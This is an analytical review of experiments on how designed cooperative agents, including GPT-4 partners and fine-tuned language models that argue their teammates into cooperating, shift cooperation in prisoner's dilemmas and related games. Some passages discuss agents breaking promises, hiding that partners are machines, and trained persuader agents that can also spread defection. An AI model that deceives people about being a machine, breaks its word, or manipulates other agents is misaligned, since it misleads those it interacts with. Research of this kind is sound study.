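*Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment run online over 20 consecutive weekdays, because a laboratory session is too short to observe long-run cooperation. Each day, participants played 20 ten-round games with randomly chosen, anonymous partners. Of the 113 people who started, 94 finished, playing about 375 games each. In each round, both players received 5 if they both cooperated and 3 if they both defected.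 If only one defected, the defector received 7 and the cooperator 1.

The first defection in a game came progressively earlier for about a week, and then its timing stabilized. Mao and colleagues found that 36 of the 94 players, or 38%, were *resilient cooperators*. They cooperated with each new partner until that partner defected, then defected for the rest of the game. From the second day on, they earned less than the others. Most of the others settled on cooperating until one of the last few rounds. Overall cooperation stayed above 84%.

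Mao and colleagues didn't plant the resilient cooperators or vary their number, so the experiment alone can't show that these players stopped the decline. To test this, the researchers simulated populations with different shares of resilient cooperators. Without any, the selfish players learned from experience and eventually defected from the first round on. When resilient cooperators made up 40% of the population, the decline stopped near round 8, as it had among the human players, and cooperation remained stable for at least 4,000 games. A share of about 10% was needed to prevent complete collapse.

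That threshold has a simple explanation. Let L be the loss from cooperating with a defector, (P − S), divided by the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, (R − P). If everybody except the resilient cooperators defects from the start, a selfish player does better to cooperate until the last round once the resilient share exceeds

L / (number of rounds − 1 + L).

Here L is 1, so the threshold is exactly 10%. It would be 20% with five rounds and 5% with twenty. The same formula gives the 13% in Andreoni and Miller's game.

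Designed agents would add little to a population like this one. If they replaced a random tenth of the players, the share of resilient cooperators would rise from 38% to about 44%. A rough calculation with the same payoffs suggests that this increase would delay the selfish players' first defection by less than one round out of ten. In a population with very few cooperators of its own, the same agents could sustain cooperation that would otherwise collapse.

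It's also unclear whether the resilient cooperators were altruists. In the exit survey, some said they wanted a good outcome for both players, others mentioned fairness or guilt, and some thought cooperating was in their own interest over such a long experiment. The last reason has some merit because, with 400 games and about 50 people in each session, players met the same partners around eight times, although they couldn't recognise them.

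### Contributors in groups and networks

Weber and Murnighan (2008), in *Suckers or Saviors?*, studied people who contribute in every round of a public goods game, whatever the rest of the group does. In four studies, when a group had one of these consistent contributors, its other members contributed more and cooperated more often. The consistent contributors didn't seem to lose by contributing, and often gained. Weber and Murnighan think the consistent contributor's example changed what the others considered normal in their group.

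The basic theory rules out this indirect effect for selfish players. But the designed share is large (25% for one contributor in a group of four), and everyone in a small group sees what everyone else gives. Results from such groups don't show whether one contributor in a hundred would have any influence beyond the few people it deals with.

*Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011) tested how far players' influence spreads through a network. Each of 24 players shared a public good with five neighbours. In some experiments, artificial players took four of the 24 positions (17%) and contributed either everything or nothing. People gave more when a neighbour gave everything, but their other neighbours did not give more as a result.

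The number of connections in a network limits what a designer can achieve. If each designed agent has five neighbours and no two agents share one, agents in 10% of the positions can directly influence at most another 50%. Suri and Watts also found that people reduced their contributions in response to stingy neighbours as readily as they raised them in response to generous ones. An ordinary free-rider can therefore cancel the effect of a designed contributor who has the same neighbours.

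Agents can have more influence if they change who interacts with whom. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) reports an experiment in which 1,024 people played a public goods game in 64 networks of about 16 people each. Some networks included bots that intervened in people's choice of partners, using only local information. Cooperation in those networks rose from 60% to 79%, whereas it usually declines in such games. Bots that played tit-for-tat were less effective. Even a single bot, about 6% of the agents in a network of this size, could increase cooperation.

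This is the strongest result for a small share of designed agents among people in a social dilemma. But the bots helped cooperators find each other, which raised what a cooperator could expect to earn. An altruistic preference doesn't give an agent that ability, and a designer can't use this method if people can't choose their partners.

### Following the minority or offsetting it

In theory, people follow a stubborn minority under strategic complements and offset it under strategic substitutes. *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes* (Fehr and Tyran, 2005) describes experiments that test whether people react in these two ways, although the experiments are not social dilemmas.

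People in groups of four played the role of firms setting prices. Each player's payoff depended on their own price and the average price of the other three. Halfway through, the experimenters announced a cut in the money supply that lowered the equilibrium price. In one version, a player did best to raise their price when the others raised theirs, and in the other, to lower it. The payoffs were otherwise the same.

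If three of the four players expect last period's prices to continue and the fourth foresees what they will do, the group in theory needs 11 periods to reach the new equilibrium under complements and only 2 under substitutes. With no far-sighted player, it needs 12 in both cases. The far-sighted player barely speeds up adjustment under complements because it does best to set a price close to the others' prices. Under substitutes, it does best to overshoot, which pulls the average price down.

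The human groups adjusted almost at once under substitutes and slowly under complements. Under substitutes, about 70% of participants went straight to the new equilibrium price, more than would be expected from the theory with one far-sighted player. Fehr and Tyran suspect that people think harder when following the crowd would hurt them more. This gives a designer reason to expect that people in a hawk-dove game would notice extra cooperators and exploit them.

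Another of their experiments had a good equilibrium and a bad one, like the stag hunt. When the payoff tables showed amounts in money, which hid the effect of the price level, groups drifted to the bad equilibrium. Several players tried to lead their group out by setting very low prices. This cost them a lot because the others did not follow, and they gave up after several periods.

A designed agent would not have to give up, but the experiment included no such agent, so it is unknown whether one in a group of four would have been enough. When the other players were computers that chose rationally, almost all participants learned to play the good equilibrium. Their difficulty therefore came mainly from their expectations of other people, which designed agents could change.

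### The 25% threshold for conventions

The best-known estimate of how large a committed minority must be to change a group's behavior, about 25%, comes from a game in which individual and group interests didn't conflict. For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues divided 194 people into ten online groups. In each round, random pairs saw a picture of a face and each person proposed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then secretly added confederates who always proposed the same alternative name. Minorities below 25% failed to change the convention, while those that reached about 25% generally succeeded.

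Someone who knew that 25% of the group used the new name would still do better to use the old one, which would match three partners in four. The new name becomes the better choice only when more than half the group uses it. A smaller minority can succeed because people judge from a handful of recent encounters, and chance sometimes gives them a run of the new name. If people remember their last 12 encounters and switch when more than half involved the new name, a given person meets that condition about 0.07% of the time with a minority of 15%, and 1.4% of the time with a minority of 25%. Each person who switches makes the new name more common, which makes others more likely to switch.

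In a prisoner's dilemma, a selfish person who has just met 12 cooperators in a row still has no reason to switch, because defecting against the next one earns more. And if a whole group converted to cooperation, each member could gain by going back to defecting, whereas nobody gains by returning to an abandoned name. The 25% figure is therefore no evidence of how many cooperators it takes to change a population facing this temptation.

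It applies better to stag hunts, but even there the number will differ from game to game. The two names were equally good, and a mismatch cost both players the same. In a stag hunt, only the hunter loses from a mismatch, and how much it loses determines how many other hunters it needs to see. (The 25% threshold in the stag hunt with payoffs of 6, 0, 3 and 1 is a coincidence. It follows from those payoffs alone.)

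### People and machines

People tend to cooperate less with a planted cooperator they know is a machine than they would with a person. Researchers call this the *machine penalty*. It also occurs outside the laboratory, where drivers are more likely to deny the right of way to a self-driving car than to a human driver.

*Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment with 1,152 people discussed earlier. Students in three Chinese cities, 144 in each of eight treatments, played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. They had a new partner every round and exchanged four short messages before each choice. The partners were either all human or all agents built on GPT-4, which was among the most capable language models when the researchers registered the study. The agents' instructions differed only in the persona. They described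 the cooperative agent as caring about both players' payoffs, the selfish agent as caring only about its own, and the fair agent as caring about both but somewhat more about its own.

Participants who knew they were playing with machines cooperated with fair agents about as much as other participants did with humans. They cooperated about half a standard deviation less with cooperative agents, and even less with selfish ones.

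The result for cooperative agents is surprising given the payoffs (R = 70, S = 10, T = 80, P = 40). By Hashidate's formula, a person needs an altruism weight of 3/4 to cooperate with a partner who is sure to defect, but only 1/6 with one who is sure to cooperate. The cooperative agents cooperated almost every time, so mildly altruistic people should have found it easiest to cooperate with them.

Participants treated fair agents much better than cooperative agents, even though defecting against either brought them 10 more points, worth 0.6 yuan, and left no person worse off. Participants may have defected against cooperative agents because a machine's points belong to nobody, but that doesn't explain why they treated fair agents better. Wang and colleagues think fair agents succeeded because they behaved like people who are willing to cooperate but withdraw when they expect to be exploited.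 Participants who played with fair agents also gave the highest estimates of how often other participants cooperated. Those who played with cooperative agents were divided between returning the agents' generosity and exploiting it.

Of the three types of agent, people cooperated most with the fair agents, which broke a few of their promises to cooperate. The types also differed in other ways, and the researchers didn't vary promise-breaking separately, so the result doesn't show that breaking promises helps. Making a cooperative agent lie occasionally might reduce people's trust in it.

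Every partner in the agent treatments was an agent, so the experiment measured how people treat designed agents, not how they treat each other when a few agents are present. For a designer, the result means that unconditional generosity can reduce even the cooperation an agent itself receives. Weber and Murnighan's consistent contributors had the opposite effect, but they were in groups whose other members could see and benefit from each other's contributions.

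### What people should know

Concealing which partners are machines reduces the penalty. In four of their treatments, Wang and colleagues told participants only that their partners were "intelligent machines or humans", and the gap between cooperative agents and human partners shrank from 0.52 standard deviations to 0.19. Some of this change may come from the comparison group, because participants who played with humans in these treatments also knew their partners might be machines. Fair agents did about as well as humans whether or not they were identified as machines, so they are the better choice for a designer who plans to disclose the use of machines or is legally required to.

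A designer can also disclose how many agents there are without identifying them. Andreoni and Miller gave their participants this kind of information, which the theory of tit-for-tat types requires. The announced share has to be large enough to affect behavior, and a 0.1% chance of meeting an agent had no detectable effect.

According to that theory, identifying the reciprocators would remove most of their influence on games between ordinary players. An experiment by Cox and colleagues (2015), which Embrey and colleagues review, casts some doubt on this. Players who moved first in a repeated prisoner's dilemma saw how the second mover had behaved in an earlier experiment. This should have made it harder for a selfish second mover to pass as a cooperator, but players cooperated more than when the histories were hidden. Cox and colleagues explain the result with a model in which people start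 from a simple guess about their partner's strategy and don't reason about what the partner thinks of them.

*Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026) fully disclosed the agent's strategy. Participants knew that they were playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a computer that would cooperate until they defected and then defect for good. They faced no uncertainty about its strategy, and no other person stood to gain from their kindness. Even so, only 1–3% of participants always chose as rational choice theory predicts, and only 3–8% did so at least 95% of the time.

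These standards are strict, because a participant could fail them while still cooperating in most rounds. Even so, the results are a reason for caution about tipping thresholds calculated from best replies. Fehr and Tyran's participants did much better against computers whose responses they knew, but they could read the best price off a table, whereas a player facing the unforgiving computer has to weigh a gain now against losses over an uncertain number of future rounds.

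### Stakes, time and shares

The main advantage of these experiments is random assignment. Suri and Watts put full contributors in some networks and free-riders in others, so they could attribute the difference in people's behaviour to the planted players. Observers of a real community can rarely do this, because cooperative people tend to seek each other out.

The amounts at stake were small. Participants in Mao and colleagues' experiment earned about $107 for a month of daily play, including a $20 bonus for staying to the end, and those in Wang and colleagues' study gave up 0.6 yuan each time they cooperated with a cooperator. Following a good example is easier when it costs so little than when it costs a day's wages. But people may also exploit a machine for pennies because they don't take the situation seriously, so higher stakes could either raise or lower cooperation.

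Short experiments can mislead as well. If Mao and colleagues had stopped after the first day, they would have counted many more conditional cooperators than the 38% who persisted. Some participants intended to cooperate at first but gave up after partners repeatedly defected on them in the final rounds. Most experiments with planted agents have lasted ten or twenty rounds, which is too short to show whether people tire of following an agent's example or learn to exploit the agent.

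In all of these experiments, the researchers also set the number of designed agents and kept them in the game regardless of what they earned. If the agents had belonged to owners who compared earnings, those owners might have withdrawn any that behaved like Mao and colleagues' resilient cooperators, who earned less than everyone else for nearly a month.

Few experiments have tested the shares that matter most to someone designing a small minority of agents. Andreoni and Miller's computers were either half of all partners or almost none, and Wang and colleagues' agents were every partner. Mao and colleagues suggest testing their predicted critical mass of about 10% in future experiments. Researchers would have to add resilient cooperators to a population with few of its own, at several shares above and below 10%, and count only the games between ordinary participants.

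## Simulations with reinforcement learners and language models

Such a test is much easier to run with software agents. A researcher can set the exact share of agents designed to be altruistic, replay the same game thousands of times, and measure cooperation among only the ordinary agents. But learning agents and language models get their behaviour from training, whereas the ordinary agents in evolutionary models follow a copying rule the researcher wrote. A different algorithm or model may therefore respond differently to the same minority.

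### Altruism as a reward

A *reinforcement learner* starts by acting more or less at random. After each action it receives a numerical reward, and it gradually shifts towards actions that have brought higher rewards. A designer can make it altruistic without changing the game by adding w times the payoffs of others to its reward, which would otherwise be only its own payoff. As with the bonus for energy-scheduling software, nobody has to pay the extra amount.

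Equilibrium theory assumes that altruists know how their actions affect others, but a learning agent has to find out. Most changes in the others' payoffs have nothing to do with the altruist's latest action, so its reward is noisier than a selfish agent's. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, note that for agents rewarded with the whole group's payoff, this problem gets worse as the group grows. An agent with a high altruism weight may therefore never learn how to help anyone.

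A designer can also reward something other than the payoffs of others. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, trained agents on the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, using four prosocial rewards:

- The utilitarian agent receives the sum of both players' payoffs, which is an altruism weight of 1.
- The kind agent receives 5 whenever it cooperates, whatever its partner does.
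- The deontological agent loses 5 if it defects against a partner who cooperated last time, and otherwise receives nothing.
- The equality agent receives 1 if both players earn the same and 0 if one exploits the other.

In this game, the first two rewards favour unconditional cooperation. The deontological reward favours cooperating with cooperators but is the same whether the agent cooperates with defectors or defects against them. The equality reward favours matching the partner's move, so mutual defection earns as much as mutual cooperation.

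Tennant and colleagues built nine types of agent: four prosocial types, their four antisocial opposites and a selfish type. Each population had 16 agents, eight of one type and one of each of the others. In every episode, each agent saw every other agent's last move, picked a partner and played. The researchers report that some moral types steered selfish agents towards more cooperation.

This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show what a small, uniform minority can do. In the population with a selfish majority, the four prosocial agents each have a different reward, and they face four antisocial agents. To test the effect of adding more agents of one moral type, Tennant and colleagues made that type half of the population. Selfish agents also have their own reason to cooperate here, since a cooperative record may get them chosen more often. Tennant and colleagues note that earlier work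 found that partner choice can produce cooperation even when every agent is selfish.

### One envious agent in five

Hughes and colleagues tested a minority of one agent. They trained groups of five in two video games about collecting apples. In Harvest, apples grow back faster near unpicked apples, and an area picked bare never recovers, so the group does best if everyone holds back. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. In both games, an agent can give up 1 point to fine another agent 50 points.

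Some agents were averse to inequality, modeled with the same formula as the enforcers in the public goods game with punishment. Since agents collect apples at different times, the researchers compared running averages of recent rewards instead of single payoffs. They tested aversion to being behind ("envy") separately from aversion to being ahead ("guilt").

In Harvest, designing one agent in five (20%) to be envious was enough to make the harvest sustainable. When the others picked too many apples, the envious agent fell behind and fined them, and they learned to hold back. Much of the gain came from the restraint of these four selfish agents.

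Enforcers also gave up very little to impose fines. In the theory of punishment, an enforcer in a group of five with the envy parameter that worked best here (α = 5) punishes if it loses less than about 0.21 for each 1 it takes from another player. In Harvest it loses 0.02. Even so, fines wiped out much of what the group had gained, because each one destroys as much value as 51 apples provide.

Envy didn't help in Cleanup, because a fine can teach an agent to stop doing something, such as picking the last apples in an area, but doesn't teach it to clean a river. Guilt worked better. When all five agents in a group felt guilty about being ahead, two cleaned regularly and the group collected many apples. But guilty agents had to make up a large part of the group, because selfish agents exploited them. Whether one designed agent is enough may therefore depend on whether cooperating means refraining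 from something or doing something.

The agent's policing also stopped working when the researchers delayed the envy signal, so that the agent felt envious some time after the others had overharvested. A fine normally follows overharvesting at once, so selfish learners can connect it to their behaviour more easily than they can connect a bare orchard to apples they picked much earlier. The designed agent thus gives the others an incentive and also makes the consequences of their behaviour easier to learn. Models in which everyone already knows the best reply leave out this effect on learning.

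### When more altruism means less sharing

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, varied the altruism weight, mostly in pairs of agents. Their reward combines a weight on the other agent's payoff with a separate preference for equal payoffs. In a harder version of Cleanup, where cleaning fails half the time, one agent always ended up cleaning while the other ate, both in selfish pairs and in pairs where each agent received the average of both rewards. With the combined preference, both agents cleaned in nine runs out of ten, and together they collected about two and a half times as much as the selfish pairs.

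The agents in those runs weighted their own payoff at 0.3 and the other's at 0.7, an altruism weight of about 2.3. As Wei and colleagues raised altruism from low levels, agents cleaned more and shared the work more evenly. At extreme weights, rewards and work were both divided much less equally. This is probably because two agents who care almost only about each other cannot both get what they want. Each would like to clean while the other eats, but if neither eats, nobody benefits, so one ends up serving the other. Tennant and colleagues mention a similar result by McKee and others, whose all-altruist groups earned more in total but divided the rewards less equally.

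This experiment doesn't show how a minority would fare, because every agent had the altruistic reward. Wei and colleagues add that their agents tended not to punish free-riders. That was harmless in a group with no free-riders, but among selfish agents it would leave them exposed, as the guilty agents in Cleanup were. Of these three studies, only the Harvest experiment by Hughes and colleagues shows a small minority with one designed preference changing the behaviour of selfish learners.

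### Training a disposition into a language model

Language models differ from these learners in two ways. They start with habits from their earlier training, and they can talk to each other.

Models differ widely in how often they cooperate. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, play a sequential prisoner's dilemma under the same conditions as people in an earlier experiment. It cooperated 97% of the time when it moved first, compared with 30% for people, and hardly reacted to changes in the payoffs. Two small models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated. A designer therefore has far more room to increase cooperation in an ordinary agent built on o3-mini than in one built on GPT-4o.

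The simplest way to change such a habit is to instruct the model. Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o either to be purely self-interested or to balance self-interest against what would happen if everyone acted as it did. It kept cooperating at high rates under both instructions and still didn't respond consistently to the payoffs.

They then used *fine-tuning*, which continues a model's training on a small set of examples and changes its internal parameters. They started with two utility functions, one selfish and the other Alger and Weibull's moral preference with κ = 0.5. For each set of payoffs, they calculated the best strategy under each function, assuming that the other player would behave as people had in the earlier experiment. They wrote out the calculation and its answer, and trained the model to produce both.

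In one of the games in their experiments, the payoffs are R = 65, S = 20, T = 80 and P = 25, and the assumed partner cooperates 28% of the time after cooperation and 11% of the time after defection. A selfish agent should learn to cooperate when it moves first, because it expects 32.6 points from cooperating and about 31 from defecting. When it moves second, it should learn to always defect. The moral agent should also learn to cooperate when it moves first, but when it moves second it should learn to return cooperation but not defection.

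The moral agent is therefore a reciprocator in this game, and reciprocators can lead selfish first movers to cooperate. By the earlier formula, they would need to make up only 11% of second movers here. Lu and colleagues found that small sets of examples shifted GPT-4o towards the intended behaviour, and that the effect carried over to setting prices and to dilemmas about self-driving cars. But these tests measured only how the trained agents behaved, not how they affected untrained ones.

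### One trained agent in a team of five

Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, trained a language model to cooperate and to persuade others to do the same. Their main test is the Red-Black Game, in which two teams of five play ten rounds. In each round, teammates speak in turn, each hearing those who spoke earlier, and then decide by majority vote whether the whole team cooperates or defects. Each team gets 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other loses 6. Three rounds count three, five and ten times as much as the rest.

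Apart from these multipliers, the payoffs are those of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, tripled and then lowered by 3, so a selfish team has no reason to cooperate in a single round.

The researchers used Kimi-K2, a large model that had cooperated most in a comparison of seven models, to write ideal contributions to the team's discussion as training examples. Each contribution had to analyse the state of the game, respond to teammates, argue from the welfare of both teams, and end with a vote to cooperate, even if the other team had just exploited them. The researchers removed any examples that argued for retaliation and used the rest to fine-tune Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model that had cooperated least. The fine-tuned model cooperates unconditionally and argues for cooperation in the discussion.

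The table shows how often teams chose to cooperate. All team members other than the designed agents are untrained copies of Qwen3-14B. The last column is a control in which the designed agents learned from general reasoning problems instead of arguments for cooperation.

| Designed agents in the team | Trained to cooperate, free to argue | Trained to cooperate, muted | Trained on general reasoning |
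|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.8% | – | 25% |
| 1 | 62.2% | 38% | 41% |
| 2 | 82% | 44% | 35% |
| 3 | 89% | 50% | 30% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% | 29% |
| 5 | 95.6% | – | 31% |

A single trained agent more than doubled cooperation. Muted agents could announce their vote but not give reasons for it, and a team with one muted agent cooperated in only 38% of rounds. Hsing and colleagues conclude that cooperation spreads through arguments. In teams with one trained agent, untrained members changed their intended vote towards cooperation 61 times after hearing the trained agent, and away from it 28 times.

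Instructions to cooperate could also produce this effect without fine-tuning. With such instructions, Kimi-K2 did worse in the same role than the small fine-tuned model it had taught, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much more capable model, did better than the fine-tuned one.

### What a vote can do

The designed agent in such a team also has a vote, and majority rule can turn a small change in individual opinion into a large change in team decisions. Suppose the untrained members vote independently. A team of five then cooperates 24.8% of the time if each member votes for cooperation about 36% of the time. If one member always votes for cooperation, only two of the other four have to join it, and the rate rises to 45% even if those four vote as before. To reach the reported 62.2%, each of the four has to vote for cooperation about 46% of the time.

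On this calculation, the increase of 37 percentage points corresponds to a shift of only 10 points in what ordinary agents want to do. The estimate is rough because it assumes that members vote independently, and they have just discussed the question. But it means that the 62.2% is not the share of ordinary agents who had come to favor cooperation.

The result for general reasoning supports the same conclusion. One agent with no training in cooperation raised the rate from 25% to 41%. This increase may be due to chance, since adding more such agents lowered the rate again. If so, chance can produce differences of 16 percentage points in this experiment. Otherwise, much of the trained agent's effect does not come from arguments for cooperation.

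Something is also wrong with the muted figures. Three or four trained agents are a majority in a team of five, so the team should cooperate if they vote for it, but the reported cooperation rate is only 50%.

One explanation is that trained agents who can't reason aloud often vote to defect, in which case muting changed their own votes as well as what their teammates heard. Another is that the muted figures are averages over both teams. Hsing and colleagues state that the opposing team in their main experiments always defects, so such an average could not exceed 50%. A team that always cooperates would produce an average of exactly 50% and a combined score of 0, which is what they report for these two cases. If so, a team with one muted agent cooperated in about 76% of rounds, more than the 62.2% with arguments. Under either explanation, the drop from 62% to 38% does not isolate the effect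 of the arguments.

If the other team always defects, cooperating loses the team 3 points in an ordinary round and 30 in the last, with no later gain. The trained agent would then be persuading its teammates to accept a loss without any change in their incentives. In the Harvest experiment and the models with reciprocators, by contrast, ordinary agents cooperate because it has become the better choice for them.

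The instructions may make such teammates easier to persuade. In the abstract version of the game, agents have to achieve the "maximum total points possible", but the instructions don't specify whether this means their own team's points or everyone's. An agent that argues for the welfare of both teams may only be persuading its teammates to interpret the task that way. An agent clearly instructed to maximise its owner's profit might be harder to persuade. The untrained agents were also small open-weight models of 8 to 24 billion parameters, and more capable models could be better at spotting arguments that would lose them points.

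Small models from other developers did respond to a trained agent. One trained Qwen agent among untrained copies of Llama 3.1 raised cooperation from 62–70%, depending on the story used to present the game, to 90–94%. The increase among copies of Mistral Small was less reliable, from 36–46% to 52–79%.

### Larger teams

Hsing and colleagues got the most striking figures when they tested larger teams, of 5, 10 and 15, in two versions of the game, one about tariffs and one about sharing computing power.

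| Team size | Designed share with one trained agent | Tariffs, none → one | Computing power, none → one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 32% → 36% | 38% → 80% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% → 98% | 42% → 100% |
| 15 | 7% | 52% → 100% | 60% → 98% |

One vote counts for much less in a team of ten than in a team of five, so very little of the increase from 40% to 98% can be the direct effect of one member's vote. If cooperation needs more than half the votes and members vote independently, that increase requires each untrained member's support to rise from about 51% to 80%, a shift of about 29 points, compared with 10 points in the teams of five.

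It is not clear why persuasion works so much better in larger groups. Hsing and colleagues suggest that each argument reaches more teammates, but everyone in a team of five hears it too, and a larger audience doesn't by itself make each listener easier to convince. They also suggest that members who have changed their minds repeat the argument. This is more plausible, because a longer discussion leaves more room for repetition.

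Each figure rests on five games, or 50 team decisions. In the tariff version, one trained agent had almost no effect in a team of five but a very large effect in a team of ten, which is a sudden jump for such a small sample. The researchers muted trained agents only in teams of five, so they didn't test what a trained agent's vote alone achieves in a larger team. If the result holds up, it would be the strongest effect of a small share of designed agents on language models, but so far it applies only to groups that discuss a question and then make a joint decision.

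### Agents that decide for themselves

Without a team vote, the same training has much less influence. Hsing and colleagues also ran a public goods game in which each agent decides how much to give. One trained agent raised the average contribution of the untrained agents from 58.5 to 65.8, about an eighth, and four trained agents raised it to 73.4. These figures exclude what the trained agents gave, so they measure only the indirect effect on untrained agents. An increase of this size also fits the modest change in opinion that the voting calculation suggests for teams of five.

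Cooperation is harder still when agents trade in private. In Sugarscape, a simulation of a small economy, 100 agents move around a grid and collect sugar and spice. Each agent needs both to survive but uses up one faster than the other, so the agents have to trade. When two agents meet, they talk, agree on an exchange, and then either deliver or cheat.

According to the paper's abstract, trained agents completed 91.5% of their trades in this game, compared with 21.6% for untrained agents. All 100 agents in the first population were trained, and none in the second were. The result shows that the training carried over to a new game, even though both populations were instructed to exploit others. It doesn't show whether a trained minority can influence ordinary agents, because the trained population had no ordinary agents in it.

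A separate test did mix the two, with trained agents who also had altruistic instructions and untrained agents who had neutral ones.

| Designed share | Trades between a trained and an untrained agent | Trades between untrained agents | Trades between untrained agents, late in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 34.8% | 17.9% |
| 20% | 82.9% | 34.5% | 9.7% |
| 40% | 78.4% | 30.2% | 30.0% |
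| 50% | 76.1% | 38.2% | 55.3% |

Untrained agents traded successfully with trained ones about four times out of five. They did not learn to treat each other any better, and their success rate among themselves hardly rose even when half the population was trained. The trained minority still helped them by giving them some reliable partners. If 20% of agents are trained and agents meet at random, an untrained agent's overall success rate rises from about 35% to 44%.

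Hsing and colleagues emphasise the last column, where success among untrained agents reaches 55.3% at a designed share of 50%. They attribute this to the agents' early experiences. Each agent records whom it trusts and revises its outlook after every encounter, so an agent whose first few trades fail becomes pessimistic and refuses later ones. In their account, good experiences keep up with bad ones only when half of all agents are trained. This is plausible and resembles a tipping threshold, but three quarters of the agents starved in the population without trained ones, so the late comparison may rest on few survivors. A share of 50% is also not a minority, and at 20% the late success rate was lower than with no trained agents.

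The contrast with the team game arises partly because agents hear the trained agent less often in a market of pairs. In a team, everyone hears it in every round. When the designed share of the market is 20%, four out of five encounters are with somebody else, and the trained agent can't influence what happens in them.

### After the trained agent leaves

Hsing and colleagues tested whether persuaded agents would keep cooperating on their own, which would let a designer withdraw the trained agents after a while. They let teams reach stable, high cooperation and then replaced the trained agents with untrained ones. Cooperation fell from 92.6% to 64.3% in teams that had one trained agent, and from 100% to 82.5% in teams that had three.

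Both figures remain well above the 24.8% for teams that never had a trained member, but this comparison makes the result look stronger than it is. The test began only once teams were cooperating, so it excluded teams that the trained agent had failed to convince. The remaining agents could also still see that both sides had been cooperating, or at least how earlier rounds had gone, and may have continued for that reason. Hsing and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a new game among the same agents would be needed to find out whether the agents themselves had changed.

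Whether cooperation lasted also depended on the game's story. It persisted almost undiminished when the game was about sharing vaccines or publishing AI safety research, but fell steeply in the abstract version and in one about an election. The researchers think that agents can rebuild a moral argument for themselves if the story gives them material for one. In the vaccine story, however, untrained Qwen agents had already scored 138 of a possible 150 points when the researchers were choosing which model to train, so some of the apparent lasting effect there may come from the model's own inclination to cooperate.

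### The same method spreads defection

This technique can also reduce cooperation. When Hsing and colleagues repeated their procedure with arguments for defecting and placed one such agent among untrained copies of Llama 3.1, cooperation fell from 62% to 13%. A cooperative agent that they built from Llama in the same way raised cooperation from 62.7% to 97%.

These changes are about the same size after accounting for the vote, though they look unequal. If untrained members vote independently, the cooperative agent raised each one's support for cooperation from 57% to 79%, and the uncooperative agent lowered it from 56% to 35%.

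One drawback of persuasion is that it can promote either cooperation or defection. Incentives can favour one side. For example, a reciprocator gives a selfish partner a reason to cooperate, which an agent arguing for defection would have to overcome. When agents influence each other only through arguments, the outcome depends on who joins the discussion and what they have learned to say. A designer can train an agent for such a group, but so can anyone else who has the same open-weight model and can get a larger model to write the training examples (300,000 in this study). Hsing and colleagues warn that malicious actors could use their method to spread deception.

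### Committed minorities and conventions

Agents can change a population's behaviour without arguments when everybody wants to do what the others do. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, studied language models that meet in pairs and try to choose the same name for something, much like the people in the experiment that produced the 25% threshold. The models remember only their recent encounters. A convention emerges without central direction, and a committed minority that always uses another name can overturn it.

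With language models, there is no single threshold for changing a convention. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), which summarises and extends this work, reports that the share required depends on both the current convention and the one the minority promotes. Some conventions change with no committed minority at all, while others change only when the committed agents are a majority. Replacing one name with another can require a very different share from the reverse, because the models as a group favour some names over others, even when all of them would work equally well. The thresholds also differ from one model to another.

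If ordinary agents already lean towards the cooperative option in a stag hunt, a very small minority may be enough to move them to it, but if they lean the other way, even a quarter of the population may have no effect. A designer would therefore have to measure which way the model in question leans. These thresholds, like the 25% figure for people, don't carry over to a prisoner's dilemma.

Flint and colleagues also found that a committed minority too small to replace a convention directly can sometimes replace it through an intermediate convention. A cooperative convention that resists its most obvious rival may therefore be less secure than it looks.
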